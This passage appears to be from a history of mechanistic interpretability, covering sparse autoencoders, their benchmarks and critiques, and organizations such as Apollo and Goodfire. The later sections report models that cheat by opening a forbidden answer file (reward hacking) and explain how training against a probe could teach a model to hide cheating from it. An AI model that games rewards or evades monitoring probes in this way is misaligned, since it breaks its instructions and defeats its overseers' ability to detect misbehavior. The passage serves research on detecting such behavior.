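Chat groups were useful for questions too small or unfinished for a post. Hackathon participants used a Discord server to get help and find teammates. Jay Bailey thanked the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack for feedback on his spreadsheet of Nanda's open problems. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention a reading group on Discord, where beginners could read papers with others.

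A newcomer who joined a chat group might not find something to do. EleutherAI, which coordinates much of its research on a public Discord server, organized its summer program because it noticed that it had no good way to bring new people into projects.

It is hard to tell how much chat groups contributed, because few of their conversations are public. A forum post from 2023 is still easy to find and cite, but someone outside a Slack group can't search its old messages. The greatest loss is probably the record of failed experiments. A beginner might tell a chat group that an idea hadn't worked but would rarely write a post about it, so others could waste time on the same idea later.

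### The dispute over publishing

Some people thought the research should be less public. In December 2022, researchers introduced H3, a language model architecture that drew on research into induction heads. People in AI safety worried that interpretability was helping companies build stronger models. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, apparently by Lawrence Chan, this prompted the discussion that led to Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023).

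Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how to share interpretability research. They advised researchers to publish low-risk work widely and to share work that could greatly improve AI capabilities with a few trusted people first. They considered finding another circuit very low-risk, but were more cautious about basic insights that could change how people design or train models. They knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that work on induction heads had been a core motivation.

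Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, preferred a large interpretability community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. One commenter thought Anthropic's work on transformer circuits was excellent but that publishing it had probably done harm. Far more people were trying to improve models than to understand them, and improving them seemed easier.

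Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, arguing that with so few people in interpretability, publishing would speed up their work much more than everyone else's. A third quoted the argument that interpretability might advance through thousands of small improvements to shared software, which would be almost impossible in secret. An academic at the University of Melbourne added that his colleagues would publish something anyway, and he would rather it was interpretability than capabilities research.

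Much of the disagreement was about whether people could learn enough about networks to make them safe without also learning how to make them more powerful. One participant doubted it, comparing the problem to quantum mechanics, which led to both nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs. He thought interpretability had done little for capabilities so far because it still explained networks so poorly. Nanda agreed that the field had achieved little for either capabilities or safety. If they were right, one could infer little from the field's small effect on capabilities about what would happen once its methods worked.

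Secrecy would have been hardest on newcomers. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that newcomers were usually outside the trusted circles that shared private documents. They also told beginners not to worry much about the risks of a first project without a mentor. Nanda agreed, saying such a project was unlikely to produce good research, "let alone accidentally produce a real capabilities advance".

### From forums to conferences

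The field became more open. From mid-2023, researchers increasingly posted their work on arXiv, a site for papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed, and submitted it to conferences. This helped people who wanted academic careers. Hobbhahn and Chan had warned that academics usually don't count blog posts as research, however good they are.

Mechanistic interpretability work also reached academics who had studied language models for years, and some were annoyed. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, complained that one paper ignored about five years of directly relevant research. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023 to discuss the divide, but many of them still preferred general machine-learning conferences or new workshops of their own. One reason, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, was that the main organization for language-processing conferences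 had restricted preprints, a policy it has since dropped.

An early meeting at MIT in 2023 was by invitation only. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop series followed in 2024, with organizers including David Bau, Max Tegmark and Kenneth Li, who had led the first Othello study. The ICML workshop that summer gave the field a regular meeting place at a major conference. Its organizers included Nanda, Chan and established academics such as Mor Geva. Both series invited longtime language researchers to speak.

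The workshops at ICML and NeurIPS also gave newcomers a more realistic goal than a full conference paper. They accepted work under review elsewhere, so a beginner could get feedback on a project and still submit it to a conference. In 2025, teams from Apart's programs had four papers at NeurIPS workshops, and one was a spotlight at the mechanistic interpretability workshop.

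## The rush into sparse autoencoders

From late 2023, much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels called SAEs the "hot topic" of mechanistic interpretability for the previous year and a half. Wiblin, summarizing his July 2025 interview with Nanda, described them as the field's biggest bet and said they fell short of early expectations.

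### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites a vector of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. *Explaining Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* gives the example of a language model that outputs "prince" because its activations are 2 times a "royal" direction, plus 0.5 times "male" and 3 times "young". The activations contain only the total, so the SAE has to find both the directions and the amounts.

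Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the standard version in *SAEBench*. With slightly simpler notation, it has three parts:

- *Encoder:* *h* = ReLU(E*x* + *e*). This turns the activations *x* into a longer list *h*, with one strength for each latent. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero.
- *Decoder:* *x̂* = D*h* + *d*. Each column of D is one latent's direction, so this adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths.
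- *Loss:* ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses.

Training adjusts E, D, *e* and *d* to make the loss small. Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and an SAE with three latents uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder, with *e* and *d* set to zero. While the model reads computer code, its activations are (−3, 4):

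| Latent | Direction | Encoder's calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 1 × (−3) + 0 × 4 = −3 | 0 |
| Computer code | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Baseball | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 × (−3) − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the code direction by 5 and gets back (−3, 4) exactly. But 1.2 times French, 6 times code and 1 times baseball also add up to (−3, 4). Without the sparsity penalty, both answers would be equally good. With λ = 1, the penalty is 5 for the single latent and 8.2 for the mixture, so training favors the single latent.

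The example also shows when the method fails. If the code has French comments, with French at strength 2, the activations become (−1, 4). The encoder gives code a strength of 3.8 and French a strength of zero, so the SAE misses the French. Directions in a real model's activations can be much closer to perpendicular, which reduces this interference, but SAEs still depend on only a few features being active at once.

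### Why it seemed to answer superposition

The superposition hypothesis also assumes that most features are absent from any given text. Older methods such as principal component analysis find at most as many directions as there are neurons, so they can't recover all the features. An SAE can have many more latents than there are neurons.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic first tried training models without superposition, but this didn't produce neurons they could interpret. A simple hypothetical case shows why. A single neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common inputs that each call for a different next word. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one input, but falls to about 0.7 if it responds to two unrelated inputs. Training therefore favors the neuron that is harder to interpret, even without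 superposition. It made more sense to leave the model unchanged and separate the features afterward.

SAEs also seemed able to find features that nobody had thought to look for, because training one requires only activations, whereas training a probe requires labeled examples of whatever the researcher is looking for. Some people hoped this would lead to what Anthropic researcher Sam Marks calls "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list everything a model represents and check the list for signs of danger.

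### From a forum post to commercial models

In late 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report from Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They trained an SAE on artificial activations made from a known set of features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Slightly to their surprise, the SAE recovered the original features. Recovery was almost complete with one to eight times as many latents as true features, and the sparsity coefficient λ could vary nearly tenfold.

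The results from a small language model looked quite different from those on artificial data, but the researchers published anyway so that others could start sooner. They followed up with a few slides about an even smaller model, tentatively estimating that a layer with 64 neurons held at least 512 features.

Conjecture's code was proprietary. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial-data experiment and released code for others to extend. It mentions two more replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

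Two papers in the autumn of 2023 showed that the method could work on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author, was affiliated with EleutherAI and MATS.

They scored the latents automatically. GPT-4 read texts on which a latent was active and wrote a description, which a language model then used to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description didn't help predict the latent's activity. In the early layers, latents scored far higher on average than neurons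 or directions found by older methods, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion sets of activations, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly.

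The researchers also switched the latent off and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. This mattered because an SAE could pick up patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. No single neuron matched the latent, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages. But the latent often didn't respond to "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where another latent was active instead. The researchers had chosen Arabic script partly because it was easy to check, so the example doesn't show how well a typical latent works.

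In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method up, training dictionaries with millions of latents. Anthropic published its results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in a progress update that its two main goals were to study how SAEs worked and to scale them to larger models.

### Fixing the autoencoder

Researchers soon found problems with the original design, and many of the new papers proposed variants to fix them:

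| Variant | What changes | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | The encoder decides whether a latent is active separately from how strongly | The sparsity penalty makes strengths too small |
| TopK | Only the *k* strongest latents stay active | λ controls the number of active latents only indirectly |
| BatchTopK | The number of active latents varies around a fixed average | Some tokens need more latents than others |
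| JumpReLU | A latent is zero below a learned threshold and unchanged above it | Weak, noisy activity, and strengths that are too small |
| Matryoshka | The first part of the dictionary must also work without the rest | Specific latents take over from general ones |
| Transcoder | The network predicts an MLP's output from its input | An SAE shows what an MLP produced, but not how |

The code example shows why the standard penalty makes strengths too small. With λ = 1, a strength of 5 gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 5. Lowering the strength to 4.5 adds an error of 0.25 but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so the loss falls to 4.75. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the gated version to avoid such side effects.

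Matryoshka SAEs address a problem called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so text about a pig should activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent. The SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the mammal direction to "pig" and leaving "mammal" off. The "mammal" latent then means "mammal, except pigs", and someone using it to find text about mammals will miss some without knowing why. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that fails on an arbitrary 5% of them. In a Matryoshka SAE, a general latent near the start of the dictionary can't rely as much on a more specific one further down.

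SAEs still had some problems after several redesigns. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both had latents that were active on a large share of tokens and often seemed meaningless. Their JumpReLU penalty counted the latents active on each token, which limited the average number active but allowed a few to be active constantly while the rest rarely were. Adding a term that grew with the square of each latent's frequency removed most of the constantly active latents and made reconstruction slightly worse.

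### A template for a first paper

A new variant made a well-defined project for a newcomer. The researcher chose a model and a layer, changed the activation function or the penalty, trained a set of SAEs, and compared them with earlier ones on two standard scores:

- *Sparsity*, called L0, is the average number of latents active on a token.
- *Fidelity* measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. One version, *loss recovered*, puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how much of its ability to predict text survives.

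Suppose the model's loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 10.0 when the activations the SAE reconstructs are set to zero. If the loss is 3.35 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces those activations, the SAE has recovered 6.65 of the 7 points, or 95%.

Better fidelity at the same sparsity was a clear, publishable result, and the experiment was easy to repeat with another model or task. After companies began releasing pretrained SAEs in 2024, newcomers could try the method on a new task without training their own. Nanda later described three common kinds of paper: small changes to the architecture, first demonstrations that SAEs could do something, and tests of SAEs on a chosen task.

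The usual approach to SAE research included little testing of whether the latents were useful. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single metric for whether an SAE was working, so they also inspected latents by hand. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most later work on improving SAEs mainly measured reconstruction at a given sparsity. They point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could score perfectly without explaining anything, by giving every possible activation vector its own latent.

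Average interpretability scores can mislead too. Smith and colleagues describe a dictionary in which most latents each respond to one pair of words, while a much smaller group does all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent because the word pairs are easy to describe, even if the latents that do the reconstruction were impossible to interpret. They recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

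### Better benchmarks, and their limits

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They scored the SAEs with eight metrics. One test copies latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. If a copied latent encodes both country and language, both answers change.

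Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other types on the usual measures, sparsity and reconstruction, but best on five of the benchmark's eight metrics. A researcher who compared only the usual measures might have rejected the design. Methods without SAEs beat SAEs on several of the tasks, but the team kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover a wide range of criteria.

David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, later audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), running each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. One test removes the latents most relevant to a class, such as a profession, and checks whether recognition of other classes suffers. With 50 latents removed, its average score was 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. In another setting, the score fell as the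 SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE was better.

He also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAE designs, each with three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measurements clearly separated the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measurements, a different design scored best with each seed. Most published variants differ more than these four did, but the result makes it hard to trust small improvements based on a single training run.

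### Comparisons with simpler methods

*AxBench* (2025) compared ways of steering a model's answers toward a chosen concept. It scored each answer by combining ratings of how well the answer brought in the concept, how relevant it was, and how fluent it was. Even simple baselines, such as asking for the concept in the prompt, outperformed sparse autoencoders.

Prompting can't replace SAEs in every use. For example, it doesn't show how the model represents a concept. But steering had been one of the most popular ways to demonstrate SAEs, and showing that turning up a latent changed the output was no longer enough.

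*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with ordinary probes trained on the original activations, using 113 datasets. The tests included difficult conditions, such as having few examples or many wrong labels. SAE probes occasionally won on single datasets, but having them available alongside the ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

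Kantamneni and Engels did this work in Nanda's MATS stream. They say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Several times they got promising results that disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong alternative. For example, an SAE latent helped them notice bad labels in a dataset of grammatical sentences, but simpler methods could find such problems too. SAEBench later adopted a version of their probing test, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the six tests he audited.

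### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was making basic SAE research a lower priority. They had tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. An ordinary probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do this. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

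The ordinary probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar data, with an AUROC of at least 0.999. A probe using one SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions. On unfamiliar prompts, its AUROC was 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some of the information the probe needed. After further training of the SAE on chat data, the gap was still 0.039.

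The comparison favored the ordinary probe in one way. The harmless training examples contained questions and the harmful ones didn't, which the team noticed because an SAE latent for question marks separated the two sets suspiciously well. They removed this and other clues before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse.

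The researchers said this experiment alone would not have made them change direction. They also cited the negative results from *AxBench* and Kantamneni's team, and poor results from using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find realistic tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods, and they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. These studies were not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind experiment and Kantamneni's paper.

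### Do the latents describe the model?

The comparisons do not establish whether the latents are features the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) examined this using transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. SAE quality scores were broadly similar for random and trained models across model sizes and layers.

One possible explanation is that a random network still gives each word its own activations, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words. Such latents would be easy to describe but wouldn't reflect anything the model learned in training. High scores alone therefore can't show that an SAE has found learned features. Researchers also need tests like the one Bricken's team used, which involves switching off a latent to see how this affects the model.

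The features an SAE learns also depend on its random initialization. Conjecture's 2022 report had assumed that a dictionary could be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two separately trained dictionaries would agree if both had found the true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the latents reappeared when they changed the random seed.

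If most of a dictionary changes with the seed, it is hard to call it the model's own list of features. The dictionaries could still contain real features, for example if each holds a different part of a much longer list. Common and distinctive features probably reappear more reliably. When Bricken's team trained a second model and dictionary, they found another Arabic script latent, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

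### Was it a fad?

In September 2025, Nanda told newcomers that the field was at "the tail end of a fad" of incremental SAE research, including papers he had worked on. He thought that this work had made some sense when SAEs might have transformed the field and each paper taught people something new, but that this was no longer true.

His criticism was narrower than the word "fad" suggests. He still recommended SAEs for investigating something strange when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, and he encouraged work on fixing their basic flaws. He also thought attribution graphs, the kind Anthropic's circuit-tracing code produces, deserved more time.

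Sam Marks had already objected to one of the inferences in the DeepMind post, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. He said the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that there had never been a strong reason to expect this. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result from SAEs, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He added that many results together had changed his mind.

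Marks saw more promise in problems where researchers lack the labeled data to train a probe. Suppose every doctor in a classifier's training data is a man, and every nurse is a woman. The classifier may learn to detect gender instead of profession, and no example separates the two. In work Marks led, a person looked through the latents the classifier relied on and removed those related to gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks agreed that this made the task less impressive but thought the argument would still hold for concepts that don't correspond to particular words.

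*Position* (2025), subtitled "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns", argues for using them to explore. Nanda himself cited an example in which researchers traced the wider misbehavior of models trained on insecure code to latents associated with movie villains. Researchers could have tested that idea with a probe, but only if they had already thought to look for movie villains.

SAEs had also seemed the best tool in an auditing game, in which teams looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Marks, who worked on it, later said that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative. That search doesn't require training an SAE, but it does require access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

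By the end of the exchange, Marks was happy to call SAEs a tool for "fancy clustering" that gives a rough link to the model's mechanisms. The commenter who had first compared them to clustering thought they could still suggest useful hypotheses. The two still disagreed about how much that was worth. Marks had never counted on a complete list of a model's features, so he had less reason to be disappointed than people who had.

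### SAEs in 2026

Researchers were still using and improving SAEs in 2026, and companies were selling tools based on them. Barez and colleagues devote much of their survey to SAEs, their variants and related methods, and also cover the known failures of SAEs, including duplicate latents and instability across seeds. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to explain latents through the model's weights, which could show what a latent does as well as when it is active.

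*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reopened the question of whether SAEs are useful for steering. It used AxBench's ratings on two layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with concepts drawn from Stack Exchange forums, and concluded that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The two papers may both be right, since SAEs can beat the baselines in some settings and still do worse in most. A newcomer who had read only the 2025 result might have stopped working on SAE steering too soon.

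*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, made the hope of recovering a model's true features look weaker. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features, the setting in which SAEs had first looked promising. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, yet explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, presumably because a small number of features accounted for most of it. Conjecture's SAEs had recovered nearly all the features in 2022, so the result evidently depends heavily on how researchers construct the data, and nobody knows which version is closer to a real language model.

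## New organizations and startups

In 2022, MATS graduates who wanted a paid job in interpretability had few employers to choose from. Over the next few years people founded several more, which differ mainly in who pays for them. Timaeus, Simplex, Decode Research and Transluce are nonprofits that depend on grants. Their funders expect good research or useful tools, which the nonprofits can give away. Goodfire, Guide Labs, Tilde and Leap Laboratories are companies whose investors expect to make money eventually. NDIF, which lets researchers run experiments on large models remotely, is public infrastructure that the US government funds through a university.

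Most of the new groups were very small. Goodfire and Transluce had about two-thirds of the staff at the seven new interpretability organizations counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The count omits Leap Laboratories, which Jessica Rumbelow gave as her affiliation on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia and employed Joseph Bloom in January 2025, had two people.

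McAleese lists Apollo Research under evaluations. By the time he published, several of its best-known interpretability researchers had already gone.

### Where Apollo's interpretability team went

Apollo announced its founding in May 2023 and worked on both interpretability and evaluations. Its founders included Lee Sharkey, who had worked on SAEs at Conjecture, and Marius Hobbhahn, who became chief executive. *Open Problems* had 29 authors, six of whom were at Apollo by January 2025.

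The team seems to have broken up that spring. In June, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) listed Goodfire as their employer in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and explained in a footnote that Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun had done most of the work at Apollo. Stefan Heimersheim moved to FAR.AI, another AI safety organization, and stayed until February 2026, according to its page *Stefan Heimersheim*. He then joined Google DeepMind.

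Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes three areas of work: scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers; monitoring AI agents; and advising governments. It doesn't mention interpretability. Apollo doesn't appear to have explained publicly why its interpretability work ended. It may have decided that scheming was more urgent, or the researchers may have wanted to work somewhere devoted to interpretability, but both are guesses.

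Apollo Research is now a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal duty to pursue a stated public good as well as profit. It has opened an office in San Francisco and sells Watcher, a product that blocks or flags harmful actions by AI coding agents.

### Taking parameters apart

The Apollo team's most distinctive project continued after the move. It aims to split up a model's parameters, rather than its activations as SAEs do. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which appeared just before the team dispersed, introduced the first method. The method tries to write a network's parameters as a sum of components, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. If a language model had one component for recalling capital cities and another for closing quotation marks, a question about the capital of France would need only the first.

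The original method required a lot of computing resources because every component was as large as the whole network. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million numbers, so 500 components would take 500 million. Researchers also had to guess beforehand how many components an input would use, and a wrong guess could spoil the result.

Bushnaq and his co-authors built each matrix from much smaller pieces. Each piece is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so for the same matrix it needs only 2,000 numbers, and 500 pieces take up no more room than the original. The method then works out which pieces matter for a given input:

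1. A very small network for each piece predicts its importance, *g*, from 0 to 1.
2. The program multiplies the piece by a random number between *g* and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 stays as it is, while one with *g* = 0 can shrink by any amount.
3. Training penalizes any change in the model's output, and also penalizes high values of *g*. Without the second penalty, the small networks could rate every piece as essential and never be wrong.

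The method can also handle backups, like those in the indirect object identification circuit, because it shrinks many pieces at once. If either of two pieces can do a job, removing one has no effect, but shrinking both does, so the method can't rate both as unimportant.

The method found the right mechanisms in every small network the researchers tried, including two that the older method could hardly handle. The researchers had built these networks for testing, so they knew the right answers. In a real model, they would also need a way to group pieces that belong to the same mechanism. The work continued at Goodfire, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduced a new version of the method for language models.

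### Goodfire's funding and customers

Before Goodfire, its chief executive, Eric Ho, founded the recruiting startup RippleMatch, where Dan Balsam, now Goodfire's chief technology officer, was the first engineer. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, McGrath left Google in March 2024 and met Ho and Balsam after writing a document that closely matched their views.

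The company has announced three rounds of funding:

| Round | Year | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series A | 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| Series B | 2026 | $150 million | B Capital |

Goodfire raised $207 million over three rounds, 23 times the government grant for NDIF. Anthropic invested in the second round, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. The third round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Like Apollo, Goodfire is a public benefit corporation.

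Goodfire first aimed its product at software developers, who would use it to debug and edit models with less retraining and less trial and error over prompts. The product became Ember, a platform that Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* presents as a way to read and program a model's "internal thoughts". In 2025, *AxBench* found that prompting steered models better than SAEs did, which is unlikely to have helped sales of that kind of product.

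By February 2026, Goodfire was offering a "model design environment" for studying a model, changing its behavior and monitoring it in use, as described in the company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. It works closely with a limited number of partners, including Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization. A couple of customers found the company through a podcast the founders appeared on in August 2024, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

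Several of these partners are interested in biology, where interpretability is especially useful because, unlike a chatbot, a model trained on DNA can't explain its output in words. Goodfire studied the internals of a Prima Mente model that works with epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes behave) and reports finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse engineering such a model. Both claims come from Goodfire's own funding announcement, and a biomarker has to hold up in new groups of patients before doctors can use it.

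### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay that questioned one of the main reasons for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He had worked on interpretability at OpenAI and had endorsed Goodfire in its first funding announcement. Researchers had long treated neurons that respond to unrelated things as evidence of superposition. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointy objects. The neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a Doberman's face or a snail's shell.

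He then used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The sampling error on the 70% is only about 4 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning, since a loose enough description will cover almost anything.

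In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers the work an important update but warns that the old and new percentages measure different things. He also quotes an observer who noticed that people at OpenAI outside interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers mostly thought the essay was fine. Nanda doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. He suggested that a neuron for pointy objects might also help represent a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

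### Should companies train on what they find?

Goodfire's critics in the safety community were more worried about what the company might do once it could read a model's internals. Booth reported in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. These probes leave the model unchanged, but Goodfire also wants to use interpretability during training. In a February 2026 essay for Goodfire, McGrath called training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers learn what they have made only after it is finished. He wanted to steer training as it happened.

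Some people in AI safety call training a model against a probe "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a probe detects cheating from one direction in a model's activations, and training penalizes the model whenever the probe responds. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by continuing to cheat but representing it in a way the probe doesn't pick up. The penalty falls in both cases, but in the second, researchers can no longer use the probe to detect the cheating.

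Goodfire proposed splitting the change that each training step makes to a model's parameters into parts that people can understand, then applying only the parts they want. A commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a question posted on LessWrong, replied that this would help only if people could interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the unwanted behavior would develop in the parts they didn't understand.

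Another commenter, who had no opinion on Goodfire itself, thought the technique wasn't always harmful. People feel bad when they believe a faraway friend is suffering, so something in the brain must respond to beliefs and not only to what a person sees, yet compassion tends to last a lifetime. The commenter wanted a theory of when such a connection is safe, but expected it to look quite different from Goodfire's work.

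*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on this technique without endorsing its use in the most advanced models. The writer argues that the technique might be very useful for safety, and that nobody would know without research. The writer also found it odd that people singled out Goodfire, since FAR.AI, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship and the writer had also worked on it.

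McGrath told critics on LessWrong that he would support using the technique in a risky training run only if researchers had a strong solution to the problem of losing the warning signal. One idea is to reserve some interpretability methods for testing, since they might still find something the model has learned to hide from the methods used in training. McGrath also promised that Goodfire would not work on AI that improves itself to the point of superintelligence.

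### Who will pay?

The critics also asked how Goodfire could repay its investors without helping the largest AI companies train more powerful models. McGrath thought those companies would make terrible customers. He argued that each would want exclusive rights, so the deal would have to be enormous, and a company paying that much would have a strong incentive to develop the technique itself. He also thought Goodfire would struggle to sell the technique without revealing how it worked.

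One critic pointed out that a large AI company could avoid these problems by buying Goodfire. McGrath wouldn't rule out such companies as customers. He might want to sell them tools for monitoring finished models, which he considered almost certainly harmless. He also thought a safe way to train models would be worthless if nobody used it on the models that mattered.

He also agreed with a commenter that training on interpretability was only one of several directions and wasn't crucial to the company's profits. The February funding announcement only partly supports that view. Goodfire described "intentional design", which includes such training, as the first pillar of its work and said it was starting to put more energy into training. It had already used interpretability to train a language model to hallucinate half as often.

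In a discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the same critic still couldn't see where more than $1.2 billion in future profits would come from, if not from helping to train the most advanced models. Another commenter thought that reliably discovering new science could be very lucrative, and that investors might also bet on an exciting field without much of a business plan.

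Goodfire extended the idea in November 2026. In one experiment, researchers gave models math puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Under ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. The company reports that adding a probe's signal to the reward sharply reduced this cheating.

The puzzles are a good first test because researchers can see whether a model opened the file, and so can catch one that has merely learned to fool the probe. Most of the behavior people worry about is much harder to check. Booth also notes that Goodfire had tried the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. The company expects larger models to have clearer internal signals. Larger models may also be better at finding ways around a probe, and tests on small models can't rule that out.

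### What the new employers changed for newcomers

The new organizations gave people somewhere to work between a training program and a large AI company. Bilal Chughtai, who had led the project on group operations at MATS, was at Apollo by January 2025. Heimersheim worked at Apollo and FAR.AI before Google DeepMind hired him. Few MATS scholars went straight to a leading lab, so a year or two at a smaller organization could help them get there.

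Goodfire also set up its own fellowship to train people in interpretability research. Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, who now mentor from Goodfire, offer MATS scholars one or two hours a week (MATS, *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*). Scholars can therefore work with Goodfire staff before applying for a job there.

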